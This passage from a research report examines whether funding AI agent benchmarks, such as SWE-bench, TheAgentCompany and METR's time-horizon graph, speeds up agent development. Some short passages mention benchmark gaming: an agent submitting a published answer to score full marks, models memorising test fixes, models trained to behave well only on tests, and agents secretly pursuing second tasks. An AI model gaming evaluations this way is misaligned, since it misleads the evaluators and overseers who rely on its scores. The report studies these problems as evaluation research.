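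| Center for AI Safety | No, if the safety came only from better planning | The rule would already exclude the research |
| Anthropic | Yes | Only if the safety benefit outweighed the acceleration |

### The argument over Aether

In August 2024 the founders of Aether, a proposed research group on the safety of language-model agents, asked for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wanted four to six people to work together for seven months. Most of their project ideas were about safety, such as measuring whether an agent can secretly pursue a second task over a long period. But one was to build a more sophisticated scaffold based on human cognition, which the founders acknowledged was more clearly relevant to capabilities.

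One commenter thought the scaffold project was risky and that the group should attempt it only if it was very good at keeping secrets or had a specific reason to believe the design would be safer. Another replied that improving scaffolds seemed good in general. This commenter argued that scaffolds are usually more transparent than models, so safety researchers would benefit from finding effective designs early. Getting the gains soon also seemed better to them than leaving an overhang that someone could exploit once AI was improving itself.

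The critic thought this was wrong about how scaffolds improve. Designs can be combined, and some that fail with weak models work with stronger ones, so there may be a series of gains rather than a single overhang to use up. The defender agreed but expected diminishing returns. Later evidence gives each some support. SWE-agent's developers dropped most of its special tools as models improved, but Starace still found large differences between scaffolds on a strong 2026 model.

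A third commenter doubted that the project could do much harm, because companies were investing hundreds of millions of dollars in agents and a small group was unlikely to find something dangerous that they would miss. Aether's initial budget was about $25,000 per person, or $150,000 for a team of six.

The critic declined to make a more detailed case against scaffold research in public, because a convincing one would have to describe the best ways to build scaffolds. This is consistent with the critic's view, but readers can't judge the argument as a result. The two main commenters disagreed less than it first appeared. The defender thought some designs could be much safer than others and did not support every kind of scaffold research equally, and the critic would have accepted a project with a specific safety case.

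### Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tried to fund research that measures agents without funding work that improves them. In November 2023, it requested proposals for benchmarks of how well agents perform consequential real-world tasks (Cotra, *Two New Requests for Proposals*, 2023). A companion request covered other research on the effects of language models, such as surveys and forecasts.

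Open Philanthropy called for proposals to build benchmarks for AI agents, offering $300,000 to $3 million per project. Experts disagreed about whether agents would soon outperform professionals at almost everything or have only a modest effect. Open Philanthropy thought existing benchmarks could not settle this, because most tested chatbots on questions or agents on games and simple web searches. It wanted tasks from real professions, and the hardest tasks would take an expert at least a few hours. Ideally, a high score would worry a sceptic and a low score would reassure someone who expected a catastrophe soon. By July 2024 it had awarded $25 million and closed the call.

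The call excluded proposals for better agent designs and gave ReAct and Reflexion as examples of ineligible work. The slides for a webinar about the two calls, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, also rule out projects to build more capable agents. But every applicant had to test at least one agent on the new benchmark. Open Philanthropy accepted that some teams might improve on existing designs while doing this, as long as that was not their main purpose. Max Nadeau, who worked on the call, expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

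Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were greater. The slides suggest keeping some benchmarks private to reduce the risk.

### The grants to Princeton and Carnegie Mellon

Two of the grants drew an objection on the Effective Altruism Forum. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan to benchmark agents on software engineering. It also gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a project led by Graham Neubig to benchmark agents on web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do.

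The critic pointed out that both professors also build agents. Narasimhan describes his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience and existing human knowledge. He had co-written ReAct and Reflexion, the call's examples of work it would not fund. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing the open-source coding agent OpenDevin, since renamed OpenHands. The funder's exclusion therefore still allowed grants to researchers who do the kind of work it ruled out.

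A commenter named Owen replied that it can be right to fund the good part of someone's work even if another part is harmful. The grant might indirectly subsidise the harmful part. For example, a laboratory that would have built the benchmark anyway could spend the money it saved on agents. But the grant might also draw the researchers' attention away from building agents. Owen thought benchmarks were relatively safe to fund because it is unusually easy to check whether the work has been done well.

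He also considered "advancing capabilities" too crude a category, since he thought it included some of the best and some of the worst things people could do. A benchmark might speed up research by giving developers a target, but he expected these benchmarks mostly to replace similar targets that developers would have used anyway.

Owen was still mildly sceptical of the grants because he suspected that most such projects produce disappointing benchmarks. The critic also questioned the size of the grants, noting that Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead a mathematics benchmark. Owen thought the amounts were normal for academic grants, though perhaps high for the work involved. Another commenter thought that funding two prominent academics might attract others to AI safety.

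The objection is strongest for the Princeton grant, because Narasimhan's group had already produced some of the most widely used agent designs. But neither side knew how the researchers would have spent their time without the money, so neither could say whether the grants increased or reduced agent development.

### What Cotra's survey asked

Before launching the calls, Ajeya Cotra, who led them, checked whether other people working on AI risk would want to stop her. She wanted to avoid the unilateralist's curse, the problem Conjecture had warned about, in which one overoptimistic group acts against everyone else's judgment.

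Cotra sent the plan to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years, and 30 replied. She asked whether the call would be positive or negative overall, ignoring what else she could do with her time.

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

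People were less comfortable with the plan than these answers suggest. When asked for their first instinct, 16 people liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the most favourable answer, still thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra could do something better with her time.

Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea whether the call would help. He feared that tests would miss the real problems and give people false confidence. Even accurate tests might achieve little, because he knew of no workable plan for responding when they revealed a dangerous ability. He expected developers either to train models until the warning signs stopped working or to realise the danger and slow down. He would have preferred to put the effort into strict limits on capabilities and other approaches to AI.

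Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on how much research on frontier agents the call would pay for. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million run that trained frontier language models in many game environments, but that fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million would probably be worthwhile. The final limit of $3 million per grant ruled out the $5 million run, but he had not said what he thought of runs costing between $1 million and $3 million.

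The survey is good evidence that the people Cotra consulted did not want to stop her. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been positive or leaning positive. But Cotra chose the sample, though she tried to represent the main schools of thought. The respondents included Nick Bostrom, Jared Kaplan and Paul Christiano, who had just published his own case for measuring agents. Her email also told people that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed the harm, which may have influenced some answers. Cotra is married to Christiano. She disclosed this and barred ARC Evals, then part of his organisation, from applying.

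The survey also provides little evidence on whether safety researchers should build better planners, because its questions covered only measuring agents. Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests for dangerous abilities than about the real-world tasks in Cotra's plan, partly because the former contribute less directly to general capabilities. Habryka's condition suggests at least some respondents would have answered differently if the call had funded agent development.

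### What funders have supported since

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened another call for proposals, described in *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for harder tests of agents, research on how to evaluate AI, and ways to give outside evaluators secure access to models. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had asked for tasks that would take an expert a few hours, but now it ideally wanted tasks that would take world-class experts several days.

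The 2025 call also came closer to research on agent design. One problem it identified was that nobody understood how "post-training enhancements" would affect a model's performance. Open Philanthropy defines these as techniques that improve a model after its initial training by changing either its weights or how people use it. A project on this question would have to compare better and worse versions of the same agent, so it could reveal which scaffolds work best even if its purpose was to make tests more accurate.

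A commenter named Søren doubted that such tests would change anyone's decisions and called developers' safety frameworks "safety-washing". The funder's representative replied that companies were not the main audience. The representative said existing test results already informed AI governance proposals, but the tests needed to be harder and more robust before people could rely on them.

Much more money has since gone to organisations that measure AI. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported about $17 million for METR, from a $38 million award that also supported work at the research organisation RAND. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. It plans to spend the money on studying what agents can do by themselves, tracking AI's ability to improve itself, testing monitoring systems and investigating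 incidents.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. This makes developers less likely to influence what METR finds or publishes through funding. But METR uses large amounts of free model access from the companies, so it still depends on them to some extent.

Coefficient Giving has also greatly increased its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and creates benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, nearly as much as the whole 2023 call awarded. The grant is for general support, which usually lets the recipient decide how to spend the money.

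The exclusion of better agent designs applied only to the 2023 call and its companion. As funders give more to whole organisations, evaluators have more freedom to decide how much agent design their measurements require. METR, for example, has released its own agent designs, which the 2023 call would have funded only as a by-product of building a benchmark.

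## Whether agent benchmarks speed up agents

Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for proposals excluded work on better agent designs, but a benchmark can lead to better agents even if its makers never try to build them. Companies may train agents to score well on it, copy its tasks or use high scores to raise money. How much this matters depends on what the companies would have done without the benchmark. A company that sells coding agents, for example, can already learn from its customers when the agents fail.

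### How a benchmark could speed up progress

Most directly, a benchmark gives developers a target. A team that changes a model can quickly find out whether the change helped by running a benchmark with automatic scoring. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued in *SWE-bench* for harder and more realistic tests, partly to help shape how people develop language models.

An automatically scored benchmark can also be used to train a model, because it supplies the tasks and scoring that reinforcement learning requires. A developer that keeps the benchmark's own tasks out of training can still train on new tasks made the same way.

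High scores can also persuade investors that agents are commercially valuable. As an example of a consequential task, Open Philanthropy cited Mustafa Suleyman's proposed test, in which an AI system has to make a million dollars. An agent that passed would worry policymakers but also attract a lot of investment.

Finally, a steady trend can speed up progress if companies plan around it. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, probably sped up the chip industry because companies could plan for the next generation of chips. If AI developers, their suppliers and their customers all expected agents to handle month-long projects by a certain date, they might prepare together, and such agents might arrive sooner.

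### SWE-bench from 2% to 97%

SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with the project's code from before anyone fixed the problem. The model has to write a fix that passes a set of tests it can't see. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, while others check that the rest of the program still works.

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported problem, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code and the human fixes changed an average of about 33, so much of the difficulty was finding the right place to edit. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems when a search program chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when it saw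 the files that the human fix had changed.

OpenAI helped make the 500-task Verified version. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted a more reliable test of autonomy for its Preparedness Framework, which tracks dangerous abilities. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, and discarded 68.3% of those for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other problems. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, with no change to the model.

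The Verified version then became a standard measure in announcements of frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The table combines figures from OpenAI, Jimenez and colleagues, SWE-bench's website and Vals AI, a testing company that publishes its own SWE-bench results.

| Date | Version | System | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
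| October 2023 | Original | Claude 2, without tools | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | Original | SWE-agent | 12.47% |
| August 2024 | Original | Best agent on the leaderboard | 20% |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o with the scaffold Agentless | 33.2% |
| July 2025 | Verified | mini-swe-agent | 65% |
| February 2026 | Verified | Best reported result | 80.9% |
| September 2026 | Verified | Claude Opus 5 with mini-swe-agent | 97.0% |

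The first and last scores are not directly comparable. Claude 2 had to write a fix without running any code, while Claude Opus 5 had an easier set of tasks and could search the project and run commands. Vals AI's results give a fairer comparison because it tests nearly every model with the same simple scaffold. With this scaffold, GPT-5 scored 69.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%, so a better scaffold cannot explain the difference.

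Memorization may explain some of the high scores on Verified. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 often failed and found serious flaws in at least 82 (59.4%). If those 82 were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. A strong model might guess what an unfair test requires, but every frontier model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the human fix or specific details for some tasks. In one case, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the problem report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced it.

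OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The quick switch supports Owen's argument about the Princeton grant, that a new benchmark mostly replaces similar targets. Without SWE-bench, developers would probably have used another coding test, though perhaps a worse one that helped them less.

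SWE-bench Verified was also a fairly narrow target. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that, by the reviewers' estimates, an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of its tasks, and that nearly half the tasks came from a single project, Django. Working on the benchmark's peculiarities may have done little to improve agents' general ability. Its widespread use shows that developers cared about the score, but we can't tell from this how much sooner good coding agents arrived.

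### From benchmark to training data

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench with 19,000 training tasks from 37 other projects. But these tasks had no working environment for testing solutions, so models could learn from them only by imitating the human fixes. The larger of two models trained on them resolved 0.70% of SWE-bench problems when a search program chose which files it saw.

Later datasets let agents run the code. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) reported that success kept rising as the number of training runs grew to 491, and predicted that more runs would help. But each environment took a lot of human work to set up, which limited the supply of tasks.

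In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created tasks more cheaply by breaking working software. For example, a program might remove a condition from a project's correct parse() function and run the tests. If a test that used to pass now fails, the broken code becomes a new task, and a language model can write the problem report. They also had language models rewrite functions badly or undo past improvements. They made 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360, or about three cents each, with about 20 hours of one person's work.

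They then collected 5,016 successful runs, mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and trained an open model on them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%, the best at the time for an open model in a single attempt. They had left SWE-bench's 12 projects out of the training tasks, so the gain did not come from training on the tested projects. They released the tasks, runs and model to "catalyze the development of stronger open-source LM agents".

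This is much clearer evidence of acceleration than the benchmark's popularity, but the acceleration is mainly for developers who were behind. The trained model still did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 58.2% with the same scaffold. A frontier developer could use the tasks for reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and might surpass existing models that way. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and frontier developers rarely disclose their training tasks.

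Other teams have continued to automate the work. *SWE-Next* (2026) describes a system that examined 102,582 pairs of code versions from real software changes and produced 2,308 usable tasks in 30 hours. The system kept only changes that made more tests pass without breaking others, much as SWE-bench had done.

### What Open Philanthropy's grant could have caused

The grant to Princeton cannot have caused SWE-bench, which came out in October 2023, a month before Open Philanthropy's call. Jimenez and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation and the software company Oracle for support. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* dates the grant to May 2024, after SWE-agent's release that March.

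The grant may have contributed to later work. Yang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for funding SWE-smith, though they do not identify the grant or say how much of the work it paid for. SWE-bench's website lists both as supporters, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and the computing companies AWS and Modal. With so many supporters, the team could probably have continued without Open Philanthropy, though perhaps more slowly.

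At least some of Open Philanthropy's money therefore helped produce training data for better agents. Open Philanthropy did not ask for this, since its call required every project to deliver a benchmark. But it is hard to fund benchmarks without also funding training data when the same team can make both using the same kind of automatically scored task.

Other grants from the call had the effect Open Philanthropy wanted. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected* cites two examples, LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills, and Cybench, which tests hacking. British and American government institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on both benchmarks before the models were released.

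### TheAgentCompany

TheAgentCompany, which Graham Neubig's group at Carnegie Mellon released in 2024, closely fits the description of the benchmark that Open Philanthropy funded there. It has 175 tasks set at an imaginary software company (Xu, Song et al., 2024). An agent can browse the company's internal websites, write code and message colleagues simulated by another language model. A finance task, for example, might require the agent to find the right director and ask about something unclear in the records.

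In a revised version of the paper, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues also gave partial credit using the formula

$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times F,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the agent finished the whole task and 0 otherwise. An agent that earned three of four points would score 0.375. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 39.3%.

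Open Philanthropy encouraged partial credit because it makes gradual progress visible. Partial credit also makes a benchmark more useful for training, since an agent that fails a long task can still learn which steps earned points.

TheAgentCompany is probably better than SWE-bench at attracting interest in agents, but less useful as a source of training data. Xu and colleagues chose which jobs to cover partly by multiplying the number of people who do each job by their typical pay, so a high score would suggest that agents could do valuable work. But people wrote and checked the tasks by hand, and some need a language model to judge the result, so it is much harder to produce 50,000 of them.

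There is no clear evidence that frontier developers have trained on TheAgentCompany or used its scores in their marketing. They could easily do either, because Xu and colleagues published the code, data and environment. Xu and colleagues ran all their tests with OpenHands, the scaffold developed by Neubig's company, so the benchmark may have helped promote that agent design.

### The dispute over METR's graph

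The same concern applies to METR's graph of time horizons, which covers much longer tasks. In an online discussion, Cole Wyeth wrote that the graph was very helpful for thinking about when advanced AI might arrive, but called it close to the worst benchmark for AI companies to optimise, because it rewards acting independently for a long time on tasks relevant to AI self-improvement. Companies could run similar tests privately, but a well-known graph lets them compete publicly.

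A METR researcher, speaking personally, agreed that it is hard to draw attention to time horizons without creating some hype, but thought the project did far more good than harm. In the researcher's view, companies already believed that AI might soon automate its own development and were aiming for this, but the public did not expect it, so the public would learn more from the graph than the companies would. The researcher also thought the graph could help policymakers and safety teams prepare.

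The researcher also described what we would see if the main effect were to drive investment in self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would choose between models by their time horizons, and leaked or public plans would include targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter. The researcher saw none of this, and thought time horizons were much harder to plan around than generations of chips. One likely reason is that engineers can choose a transistor's size before making it, whereas METR can measure a model's time horizon only once the model exists.

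These would be signs of a large effect, and a smaller one could easily go unnoticed. For example, an investor might put more money into AI after seeing the graph without mentioning the graph in a contract.

Another participant, writing as an employee of a frontier developer, said that companies care less about benchmarks than outsiders think, since most users know nothing about them. The participant said the company had its own reasons to want agents that could do long tasks and AI research, and that METR's benchmark had "nothing to do with it". This account is useful but not neutral. But companies include SWE-bench Verified scores in model announcements, which suggests that they expect at least some readers to care about them.

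There is little public evidence that developers have since adopted time horizons as targets. OpenAI now does something similar by grouping its own internal research tasks by how long they would take a person, but it has not linked them to a METR target. For now, the graph looks more like a description of what companies were already trying to do than a cause of it.

### Designing benchmarks that speed up agents less

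Keeping tasks private makes it harder for developers to train on them. METR does this with many of its tasks, though mainly to keep its results accurate. For SWE-bench Multimodal, a later version with visual problems, the SWE-bench team kept evaluation of the test tasks private, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by OpenLM. Developers can still train on similar tasks, so privacy does more to keep results accurate than to stop benchmarks from speeding up agents.

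Keeping a benchmark private also makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could discover the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because it had access to the tasks and tests, and an outsider could not do the same for a fully private benchmark. Access can also be unequal. Coefficient Giving notes that OpenAI had access to the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath when it reported that o3 had scored 25%. Coefficient Giving recommends keeping some representative tasks private and comparing scores on the public and private parts. If an agent scored 80% on the public part and 60% on the private part, evaluators would have good reason to suspect it had trained on the public tasks.

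METR also chose not to publish a leaderboard or colour its graph by company. This makes the competition less prominent, and policymakers lose little because they mostly need the overall trend. But anyone can rank the models from the published numbers, and people sometimes learn something important from rankings. For example, GPT-4's score on an easier version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. OpenAI cited this as a reason to consider improvements made by outsiders when assessing a model's risks.

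Delaying results would do much more harm. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so a graph published six months late would show the public time horizons less than a third as long as those of the latest agents, while developers would still have their own tests. The METR researcher considered publishing less often, seeking less publicity and even making a worse benchmark, but found none of these appealing in current conditions.

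A worse benchmark might be a poor target for improving agents and a good one for teaching them to cheat. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 records of agents' attempts at tasks from 15 benchmarks. One task asked for an efficient way to sort numbers but pointed to an optimal solution that was already public. The agent submitted the published answer and received full marks. Shao and colleagues measure the resulting inflation as

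$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. The gap was between 0.45 and 1.00 in the cases where they could make this comparison. Those cases are not typical of all benchmark results, but a developer who trained on such tasks would be rewarding agents for finding shortcuts.

Evaluators can instead measure something they want developers to improve. If companies competed to reduce how often agents cheat or delete other people's files, competition could make agents safer. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how well agents perform when they try, so its 2023 call excluded tests of agents' values and of whether they refuse harmful requests. Safety tests cannot measure this, and developers may train models to behave well only on the test.

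In its later call, Coefficient Giving compromised by preferring tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to tests of general skills, such as ordinary programming. Governments learn more about the danger from a hacking test, and developers get less help with their main products. But someone could use published hacking tasks to train a model to attack computers, so keeping them private matters more than it does for ordinary coding tasks. Coefficient Giving also asked for tests of AI research ability, which is both an important warning sign and the kind of target that worried Wyeth.
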